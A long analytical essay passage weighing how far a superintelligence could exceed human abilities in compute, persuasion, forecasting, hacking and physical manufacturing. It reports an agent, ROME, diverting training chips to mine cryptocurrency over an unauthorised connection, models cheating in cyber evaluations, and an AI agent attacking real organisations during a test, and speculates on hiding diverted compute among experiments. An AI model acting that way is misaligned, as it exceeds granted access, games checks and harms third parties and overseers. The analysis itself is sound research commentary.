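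Better judgement about which experiments to run could free computing power for final runs. Suppose final runs take 10% of a company's research compute and experiments take the other 90%. If an AI system chose experiments well enough to halve the compute they need, it would free 45% of the total, enough to make the final runs 5.5 times as large. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a saving of about this size on small problems in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, but no one has shown that this would carry over to a whole company.

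Companies are already moving compute towards AI systems that do research. The share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%. It might, for example, have risen from 0.1% to 10%. OpenAI notes that such figures do not by themselves measure research progress.

Even when AI does all the research, running AI researchers may not be the best use of a large share of the chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company at that stage would use only 5% to 10% of its compute to run its AI researchers and 35% for their experiments.

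### When moving compute pays

Suppose a company uses 10 units of compute to run AI researchers and 90 for experiments, and an AI system proposes changing this to 40 and 60. The result depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments, which is also the main disagreement over whether compute will be a bottleneck. Two simple formulas give opposite answers about whether the change would help.

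In the first, which has the same form as Cotra's, each input can partly replace the other:

output = labour^0.4 × experiments^0.6

Labour quadruples, which multiplies output by 4^0.4, or 1.74. Experiments fall to two-thirds of their old level, which multiplies output by (2/3)^0.6, or 0.78. Together these changes raise output by about 36%.

In the other formula, research needs labour and experiments in a fixed ratio of 10 to 90. With 60 units of experiments left, research can use only 6.7 units of labour. The other 33.3 units of labour add nothing, and output falls by a third.

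| Labour and experiments | Output if each can partly replace the other | Output in fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 and 80 | 123 | 89 |
| 40 and 60 | 136 | 67 |
| 70 and 30 | 113 | 33 |

Even in the favourable case, output peaks at a 40/60 split and falls beyond it, because the best division under this formula always matches the exponents.

A company that already divides its compute well would gain nothing from the change. Cunningham and colleagues rely on the standard economic result that when a firm spends efficiently, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity, which in this formula is the exponent. If the split of 10 and 90 was efficient, the exponents must be about 0.1 and 0.9, and moving to 40 and 60 would cut output by about 20%. The company could get the 36% gain only if it had misjudged the split, or if its models had improved so quickly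 that it had not yet adjusted. OpenAI's 100-fold shift suggests that people can make large adjustments within months, which would leave less for a superintelligence to correct.

Nobody has measured which formula is more accurate. Cunningham and colleagues add that it is unclear whether larger training runs need more experiments. If they do, the best division of computing power between experiments and training would keep changing as models grew, and a system that tracked it closely would have a lasting advantage over managers who reviewed it twice a year.

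A company could also move compute from serving customers to research. If OpenAI had taken the $1.8 billion it spent on serving users in 2024 and used it for research instead, it would have had about a third more research compute. It could have done this only once, and it would have lost the revenue from those users.

### Using compute without permission

At least one AI agent has used computing power for a purpose that nobody set. The technical report *Let It Flow* (2025) gives the developers' own account of ROME, an Alibaba-linked coding agent that mined cryptocurrency. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal machines and patterns typical of mining. The developers first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the alerts recurred in later runs, at times that matched episodes in which ROME was using tools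 and running code.

The logs showed that ROME, on its own initiative, had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and used some of the chips provided for its training to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its instructions or necessary for its tasks. The developers call the behaviour a side effect of reinforcement learning, but they do not explain how mining could have helped ROME earn a higher score.

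This evidence comes only from the developers, who don't say how many chips ROME diverted or how much money the mining made. ROME misused chips they had already set aside for its training and did not obtain new hardware. They also describe no attempt by ROME to use the chips to run more copies of itself or improve itself. The incident shows that an agent can divert compute, but not that it can build up a large supply.

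Whether a superintelligence could divert a large amount of computing power unnoticed is speculative. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. One per cent of that is 17,000 chips, which would cost about $300 million a year to rent at $2 an hour each. An owner has good reason to look for a loss of that size. But it could be well hidden in computing power used for research, where chips often stand idle between experiments and many jobs fail. An AI system that designed experiments might pass off its own project as one of them. In ROME's case, the first sign came from network traffic, not its training records, so a project that sent nothing outside might have gone undetected for longer.

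### Buying compute

AI companies already use their models' success to get more compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic then agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent part of one data centre and all of another, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 H100s. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Much of the money comes from investors who expect future profits, so a company can buy more compute than its current revenue covers.

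People made all these decisions, so the claim that a superintelligence could buy computing power on this scale for itself is speculative. At $2 per chip per hour, $1 billion would rent only about 57,000 H100s for a year, about 3% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

A buyer with unlimited money would still depend on how many chips exist. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and Epoch estimates that 12 to 16 million of them were in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15% to 20% of the operating supply. If they start with 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, they will have 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's supply. Epoch thinks that demand from these two companies probably explains why chip rental prices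 rose by about 30% in 2026.

Producing chips at a faster rate would take an enormous amount of money. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Epoch calculates that once the leading companies use most of the supply, spending would have to more than double every year for their compute to keep quadrupling. It considers this feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

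The chips also need electricity. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts for each H100 equivalent. At that rate, another 10 million H100 equivalents would need 11 gigawatts, about as much as 11 large nuclear reactors produce, though newer chips do more work with the same power. Data centres also need local consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report in *The Economist* that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

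A superintelligence that could not get more chips might wait for computation to become cheaper. At the rate Genewein and colleagues consider conservative, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Its rivals would also benefit from the lower prices. In attacking and defending computer networks, for example, both sides would have reason to run far more AI, and cheaper computation might give neither an advantage.

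## Persuasion, forecasting and breaking into computers

A superintelligence with plenty of computing power would still need ways to affect the world outside its data centre. Three of the abilities people attribute to it require little more than a network connection: changing people's minds, predicting what people and institutions will do, and breaking into computers. Researchers have compared AI models with human experts at persuasion and forecasting, and have measured the models' hacking ability by how long the same tasks would take an expert.

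### What makes an AI persuasive

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to change what people believe or do through language, without coercion. Persuasion can involve deception, but true statements can also persuade, and a lie fails to persuade if nobody believes it. Persuasion also differs from exposure, which is the number of people a message reaches. An advertisement that persuades one in a thousand viewers gains 50,000 supporters if 50 million people see it, while a speaker who persuades half of an audience of 200 gains 100.

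*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes, then rated it again. In the average condition, the conversation moved people 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained.

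The experiments varied the models and their instructions to find out what made them more persuasive.

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Training that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times the training compute | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

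The training in the second row used records of 56,000 earlier conversations to teach a separate model to predict how much each reply would persuade the other person. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a model with only 8 billion weights from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o. The method helped the leading commercial models much less. Their developers' ordinary training also affected how persuasive they were. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size differed by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundred times as much compute.

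The small effect of personal information contrasts with an earlier study of 900 people by Salvi and colleagues. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that in that study, GPT-4 with personal information had 81% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. But that comparison changes both the speaker and the information, so it cannot show how much the information contributed.

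The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, but a larger share of those claims was wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims. A model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

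### AI against expert persuaders

These experiments did not compare the models with human persuaders, but *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did. Its human persuaders included the top tenth of entrants in a persuasion tournament, canvassers who had each held thousands of fundraising conversations, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

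| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tournament entrants | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | 12.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was not statistically significant. None of the 275 people had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

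The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. When the experimenters limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many claims were wrong.

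The AI was also better at getting people to act. When people were given a £1 bonus, those who had talked to the AI gave Save the Children 21 pence more than a control group did. Those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave 7 pence more than the control group. But the sums were very small, and the researchers could no longer detect either effect when they offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later.

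All these conversations were in text and between strangers. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that AI could also persuade by voice, but it tested only 24 people that way and had no human speakers for comparison. A doctor or friend the listener already trusts might be more persuasive than any current model.

### How far persuasion could go

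Some people expect a superintelligence to be able to talk almost anyone into almost anything. One reason is that AI has already outperformed the best human persuaders in one setting, so human ability is not a ceiling. An AI system can also learn from far more conversations than any person could hold, measuring opinion after each one. Tests so far have mostly used single conversations of about 15 minutes, while hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week. A system that someone consulted daily for years would have many more chances to influence them. A superintelligence might not need to persuade the public if it could win over a few people with the right access or authority.

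The main objection is that the listener's resistance limits persuasion, however skilled the speaker is. Once the researchers allowed for chance, the typical spread in ability within each group of human persuaders was only about 0.7 points. Years of training gave debaters an advantage of less than 4 points over a random online worker. If skill made a large difference, the best debaters should have stood out more.

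The AI's own advantage may also be close to its limit. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, added about 4 points. If tripling it again added another 4 points, the AI would need about 110 claims to get them. At its present number of words per claim, that is almost 6,000 words, which would take around 25 minutes to read, while the conversation lasts 14 minutes. Gains from extra computing power are also slow. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase, a million times as much compute would add fewer than 10 points, and among the leading commercial models the experiments found no reliable gain from size.

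Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had disappeared.

These results make it unlikely that a single text conversation, even with a superintelligence, could change most people's politics. They are much weaker evidence about a long relationship, or an effort aimed at one person whom the system had studied closely, because no experiment has tested either. People may also be less resistant in some circumstances. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans.

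AI has out-persuaded experts in short text conversations with strangers. If measured trends continue, its persuasiveness will rise by a few more points. The claim that a superintelligence could persuade nearly anyone to act against their interests or strongest convictions is speculative.

### Forecasting against the best humans

Persuading people is more useful to a system that can also predict what they will do. Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments, set the human standard.

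In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that the best model had an average score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, its forecasting test, while superforecasters scored 0.081 (lower is better). The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to match superforecasters in late 2026. In July 2026, slightly earlier than expected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, divides each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models.

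Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, working mostly alone, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the result, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that comparing scores for forecasts made at different times becomes less reliable as the gap grows.

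Good Judgment also complains that the models could copy the market price. Half the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and forecasters can see the current price, which is a good estimate of the probability. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked how much the forecasters improved on it. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. On an index where always answering 50% scores 50, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 71. The superforecasters, who had also seen prices, scored 75.6, and Cassi's system scored 76.6. The best system therefore seems to add something, but much of the accuracy of many others may come from human traders.

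The forecasting site Metaculus runs a comparison that avoids both problems. Its professional forecasters answer the same new questions as the AI systems at about the same time, and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from the AI systems. It then compares a team of ten professionals with the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

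In the second quarter of 2025 the AI team lost clearly, scoring −20.03. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports that its score had reached −1.25 by the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the latest score as −0.26, a gap that could easily be due to chance. People still took the top four individual places. A larger team of all 274 AI systems scored worse, at −12.08.

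AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. If they keep improving at the current rate, they should soon become more accurate, though there may be less room for improvement than the trend suggests.

Conditional forecasts matter more for gaining influence. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, points out that a planner needs forecasts of this kind, such as what would happen to crime if a city cut its police budget. About a year ago, models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, and the experts Alexander spoke to think models still trail superforecasters. Even ordinary forecasts can fail badly in an unusual field. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems,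 was proved in November.

AI has been shown to match top forecasters over short periods and is projected to surpass them soon. It is speculative that a superintelligence could foresee events years ahead well enough to steer them. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a fifteen-year study in which experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. The experts may have lacked skill, or the task may have been impossible.

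### Strategy when opponents adapt

Strategy is the ability to reach a distant goal while other people try to prevent it. AI has been better at this than humans in chess for decades, but chess is unusually easy to measure. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, every game ends with a clear result, and a program can play millions of games.

Few of these conditions hold in business, diplomacy or war. Sotala's paper cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who group warfare with poker as activities where good decisions reliably improve the odds but luck still matters a great deal. Luck makes skill hard to detect. If one strategist would win 55% of evenly matched contests and another 50%, a researcher would need almost 800 contests to have a good chance of telling them apart. A poker program can play that many hands in moments, but a war can't be repeated to collect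 that much data.

Opponents also learn, so a strategy that works in a test may fail as soon as rivals recognise it. A high score against last year's opponents is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will do against next year's. Some opponents cannot be exploited at all. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses completely at random will lose only a third of the rounds on average, even against a superintelligence.

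Games can still help to separate skill from luck. Alexander describes an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute with Freeciv, a free strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can return to a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what difference it makes. This lets them test whether a model can predict the effects of an action, which they can't do with real history because it can't be replayed. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that in 2026 Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 became the first models to improve substantially over ten attempts at a board game. But that game is cooperative, so no rival is trying to predict the model's moves.

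Current models show superhuman strategy in some games with fixed rules. It is reasonable to expect them to get better at simulations, but no one has measured a trend that could be used to estimate how much of this skill carries over to real conflicts. The claim that a superintelligence would reliably outmanoeuvre governments and companies is speculative, especially if its opponents also had advanced AI.

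### Finding and using software flaws

Breaking into computers is easier to measure, because an attempt either succeeds or fails. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking abilities since 2023. Some of its tests are puzzles in which a model must find a weakness in a program and use it to retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could solve the expert-level puzzles. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

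Puzzles test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network in which an attacker has to complete 32 steps in a row to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version succeeded in six of ten. That version also completed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, in three of ten attempts.

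AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long they would take a human expert. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late 2025, this was 16 minutes. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the figure had been doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did far better than that trend predicted. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks, which take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt, so the test had become too easy to measure the best models.

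Outside the tests, Cunningham and Rush found in an August note for METR that the public discovery of software flaws had accelerated sharply, more than discovery in mathematics.

The tests leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. AISI's simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the models began with access to the network. AISI says it cannot tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It also found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so the scores may be unreliable.

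During one of AISI's own routine cyber evaluations, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI later investigated why one of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5, had pursued an attack on the software supply chain, which involves tampering with software that other people rely on. This is mainly evidence about the model's inclination rather than its ability, because attempting such an attack is much easier than completing one against watchful defenders.

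### Attackers and defenders with the same tools

If AI makes flaws much easier to find, either attackers or defenders could benefit more. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything. Attackers can also choose the target and the time, and failed attempts do them little harm. When defenders find a flaw, someone still has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, and many old devices never receive updates.

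Dangerous cyber capabilities also spread to open-weight models, whose safeguards users can remove. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI cautions that this does not show whether open models will match the more recent jump to Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

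Defenders could have an advantage because they can get access to code and AI models before attackers do. A company can search its own programs before it releases them, including code that outsiders never see. AI developers can give trusted defenders a new model months before attackers have anything similar. A fix also protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each target separately.

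Two of the defenders' advantages depend on numbers that nobody has measured well. One is how much the flaws found by defenders and attackers overlap. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and an AI tool finds 90 of them, which the defenders fix. If attackers then run the same tool and it looks for the same 90, they find nothing. But if each search has an independent 90% chance of finding each flaw, the attackers will find about nine of the remaining ten, and one may be enough to break in. Copies of a model tend to miss the same flaws, which favours whoever searches first, but an attacker with a newer model or more computing power could find flaws that the defenders missed.

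The other is the chance of detection. If each step of a 32-step attack has a 5% chance of alerting someone, an intruder has about a 19% chance of finishing unnoticed. At 10% a step, the chance falls to about 3%. An attacker could try many organisations until one attempt succeeded, but this works poorly against a specific well-guarded target, such as the computers that hold an AI company's model weights.

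The balance between attackers and defenders probably differs between kinds of system. A large software company that searches its own code with the latest models and updates its machines within days could become safer than it is now. A hospital with equipment that nobody can update would be in more danger, even if the defenders' tools were slightly better than the attackers'. AISI is building tests with active defenders, which should give the first good measurements of how much monitoring and rapid response slow an AI attacker.

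AI has been shown to find and exploit flaws, and to take over small, poorly defended networks once it has a way in. Given the strong recent trend, its ability to complete longer attacks is likely to keep growing. The claim that a superintelligence could break into any computer it chose is speculative. By definition it would find flaws that large teams of experts missed, but its targets might run software that other AI systems had already searched for flaws, or code mathematically proven to lack certain kinds of flaw. It could not reach a computer with no network connection unless it persuaded someone to help.

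## Building things in the physical world, and the limits no intelligence removes

To produce new medicines, machines or power plants, a superintelligence would need a way to move matter around as well as a network connection. People who expect it to do this quickly usually point to machines the size of molecules, or to an industry of robots that builds more robots.

### Machines the size of molecules

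Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares base their argument for molecular machines on biology in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can copy themselves in less than a day, so microscopic self-copying factories are physically possible. Algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that follow genetic instructions to join amino acids into proteins. A designer who understood proteins well enough could put ribosomes to uses that never evolved in nature.

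They also argue that biology is far from the best that physics allows. Evolution makes small changes that mostly have to be useful on their own, so it rarely reaches a design that is useless until complete. Proteins hold their shape mainly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds in diamond. In 1998 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas designed an artificial red blood cell built around a tiny pressure vessel of diamond or a similar crystal. By his calculation, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells, but nobody knows how to make one.

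Eric Drexler proposed a way to build such things in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* and worked out the engineering in *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules collide at random, and chemists choose conditions in which the right ones tend to react. In Drexler's mechanosynthesis, a machine holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot. His factories would contain vast numbers of these machines, controlled by computers. Conveyors would carry the parts, and larger machines would join small parts into big ones. He estimated that each machine could perform about a million reactions a second and make errors as rarely as a computer's switches do.

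Even at a million atoms a second, one machine would need 1.6 billion years to assemble a gram of carbon, which contains about 5 × 10^22 atoms. Finishing in an hour would take about 14 trillion machines. The proposal therefore depends on machines that build more machines, and the hard part would be making the first one. Yudkowsky and Soares write that factories of the kind Drexler describes could double in number every hour. At that rate, one factory would become more than 14 trillion in less than two days.

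### Smalley's objections and the evidence since

Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1996, thought such machines were impossible. He and Drexler argued about it in letters published in Baum (2003), *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Smalley's first objection was that controlling every atom in a reaction would require many "fingers", which would be too fat to fit and would stick to the atoms they held. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that his machines would position whole molecules, whose atoms stay bonded to their neighbours. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* adds that the problem cannot be fundamental, because ribosomes already build precise structures by positioning molecules.

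Smalley's other objection was stronger. He wrote that two molecules pushed together will react, but usually not in the way the designer wants. Enzymes get precise results because a large group of atoms guides the reaction, he argued, but they need water, and nothing that works in water can make steel or a silicon crystal. He thought the reactions that mechanical positioning could reliably produce would be "a very, very short list". Drexler answered that careful positioning prevents most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart, and that designers could choose reactions that work. He later told Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, that his proposal does not include a machine that could make any possible object.

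Neither man had experiments that could settle the matter. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the idea in *Molecular Self-Assembly* and concluded that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such factories would eventually reach. The committee also noted that a computer model can show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it.

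Twenty years later there is some direct evidence. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen points on a silicon chip. They worked at 4 degrees above absolute zero, with the chip facing a surface dotted with specially designed molecules, each of which carried one carbon pair. Each placement had four steps:

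1. They removed two hydrogen atoms from the chip's coating, which left two reactive spots.
2. They stripped away the iodine atom that capped a molecule's carbon pair.
3. They brought the chip closer in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonded to the silicon.
4. They pulled the chip back, which broke the bond between the carbon pair and the rest of the molecule and left the pair on the chip.

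This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93%). They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms, with success rates of 92% and 84% in two arrangements. The reactions used no enzyme and no liquid, so Smalley was wrong to think precise chemistry of this kind always needs them. His doubt about the length of the list still stands. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes the set of reactions as "small but growing" and says the experiments do not amount to a molecular assembler.

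These experiments are still far from producing a working machine. The biggest pattern Cowie and colleagues made was an X of 18 carbon atoms lying on the surface. One of Drexler's designs, a molecular gear, has about 3,500 atoms. Placing them two at a time would take 1,750 steps, and to have a 50% chance of making no mistakes, the error rate would have to be about one in 2,500 steps. The 2026 experiments failed about one time in 15 at the easiest kind of placement. A way of correcting mistakes would make a higher error rate acceptable, but the gear is also three-dimensional and would be only a small part of a factory.

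### Possible, designable and buildable

Something is physically possible if no law of nature rules it out. That does not mean a designer could get it right with little trial and error, or that anyone could build it soon.

Even a huge industry can remain far short of what physics allows for decades. In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books ever written would fit in a cube a two-hundredth of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. He knew this was possible because DNA stores information even more densely. More than sixty years later, according to Yudkowsky and Soares, the storage element of a two-terabyte memory card holds about a fifty-seventh as much as Feynman's cube would and is nearly five times as wide.

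The middle question matters most for a superintelligence, because its advantage would be better thinking. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from the same supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it would still have to wait for some experiments, but they expect thought to replace most trial and error. They suggest it could run better tests, and could also skip a test by making a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true.

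People have successfully skipped a test in this way. Engineers gave the GPS satellites one clock setting that allowed for Einstein's theory and one that did not. The approach gets harder when there are many unknowns, because a device with ten uncertain features, each of which could turn out two ways, would have to work under 1,024 combinations.

Some designs also fail because of an assumption the designers never thought to doubt. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as almost inert. A superintelligence might have noticed that this assumption was untested, but it would still have needed a measurement to learn how the lithium behaved.

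The carbon experiments are a more recent example. For a placement to succeed, the bond holding the carbon to its molecule has to break before the bond to the chip does. A simple calculation gave the bond that had to break a strength of 5.200 electronvolts, slightly more than the other bond's 5.139. In the laboratory, the right bond nearly always broke, and a fuller simulation of the whole movement predicted this correctly. Good calculations can therefore replace some experiments here, but an experiment was needed to show which calculation to trust.

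Automated laboratories could speed up the remaining trial and error. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix and heat powders to make new materials. Its team reported in 2023 that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists disputed whether the compounds were new, so confirming what the robots had made took longer than making it.

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that early superhuman systems might be unable to build what physics allows. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could, because they think the problem mostly requires thinking and do not expect the testing to take very long. In *Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?*, they call the particular technologies in their book speculative but think it is easier to predict that a superintelligence's technology would come close to physical limits. Biology shows that some microscopic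 self-copying machines are possible. The claim that a superintelligence could soon build much better ones is speculative, because it depends on how much testing the designs would need, which nobody has measured.

### An industry that builds itself

The case for a self-expanding robot industry does not depend on new science. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work that people do, including controlling robots. Factories today cannot multiply quickly because they need human workers, who cannot be manufactured. If robots did the work, a factory's output could be used to build more factories and robots.

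How fast the stock of machinery grows depends heavily on how much output is reinvested. As a simplified example, suppose each $100 of machinery produces $80 of new goods a year and loses $10 of its value to wear. If all the output becomes new machinery, the stock grows by 70% a year and doubles in about 16 months. If people consume four-fifths of the output, roughly as they do now, only $16 goes back into machinery, so the stock grows by 6% a year and takes about 12 years to double.

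Binder estimated how fast physical output could grow without human labour, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With American production methods of 2017, output could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the result, because they are a small share of total output. *The industrial explosion* also estimates that fully automated factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. It forecasts an earlier stage in which AI directs human workers and raises physical output tenfold within a few years.

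These projections rest on good data. Their weak point is the assumption that AI-controlled robots could do every job in mining, construction and manufacturing. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers freed from the other nineteen could do it until output had grown twentyfold. This would work only if those workers had the right skills and lived in the right places.

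Robots in 2026 are a long way from this. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output was doubling every six months, but most of the robots could do little useful work, and customers bought them mainly for research or publicity. Manufacturers made about 570,000 industrial robot arms, which are much more useful, but their output doubles only about every eight years.

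Denain and Rivière then ask what would happen if robots suddenly became good enough to create enormous demand at the end of 2027.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Achievable yearly rate by end of 2030 | Ambitious but plausible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drone | 16 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

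Humanoid robots face the tightest limits. Each one needs 20 to 40 reducers, the precise gear units that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Current world output of the scarcest types is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Building ten million a year would also require factory space equal to about 20 of Tesla's largest plants. Even if they worked around the clock, ten million robots would be few compared with a world workforce of more than three billion people.

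The estimates assume that ordinary managers and engineers run the expansion, and a superintelligence might do better. Tesla's Shanghai factory produced trial cars eight months after construction began, while comparable projects in most Western countries take two years or more. Concrete sets at about the same speed in both places, so most of the difference must come from planning, permits, suppliers and labour. A superintelligence could improve at least some of these if people let it.

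Chip plants take longer to build than car factories because their equipment is much harder to make and adjust. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, started building its first plant in Arizona in April 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Adding power is also slow. American power projects that opened in 2023 had typically applied for a grid connection about five years earlier. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes four years to double the first time and two years the second. An industry that could eventually double every year would therefore grow much more slowly in its first few years.

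### Six kinds of limit

Better planning can shorten a construction project, but some limits would apply to any intelligence. Genewein and colleagues sort them into six kinds.

| Kind of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Physics | No signal travels faster than light |
| Real time | A test on a living animal takes as long as the animal's body takes to respond |
| Manipulation of matter | Some arrangements of atoms cannot exist, and the others take time and energy to make |
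| Ignorance | No measurement is perfectly precise |
| Computational complexity | Some problems have no known method that is fast in every case |
| Logic | No program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop |

Some physical limits would affect a superintelligence more than they affect people. Light needs at least 67 thousandths of a second to travel halfway round the world. People hardly notice that delay, but it would seem like 11 minutes to a mind that thought 10,000 times as fast as a human, a speed Yudkowsky and Soares consider likely. A superintelligence spread over several continents would therefore have to let its parts work fairly independently.

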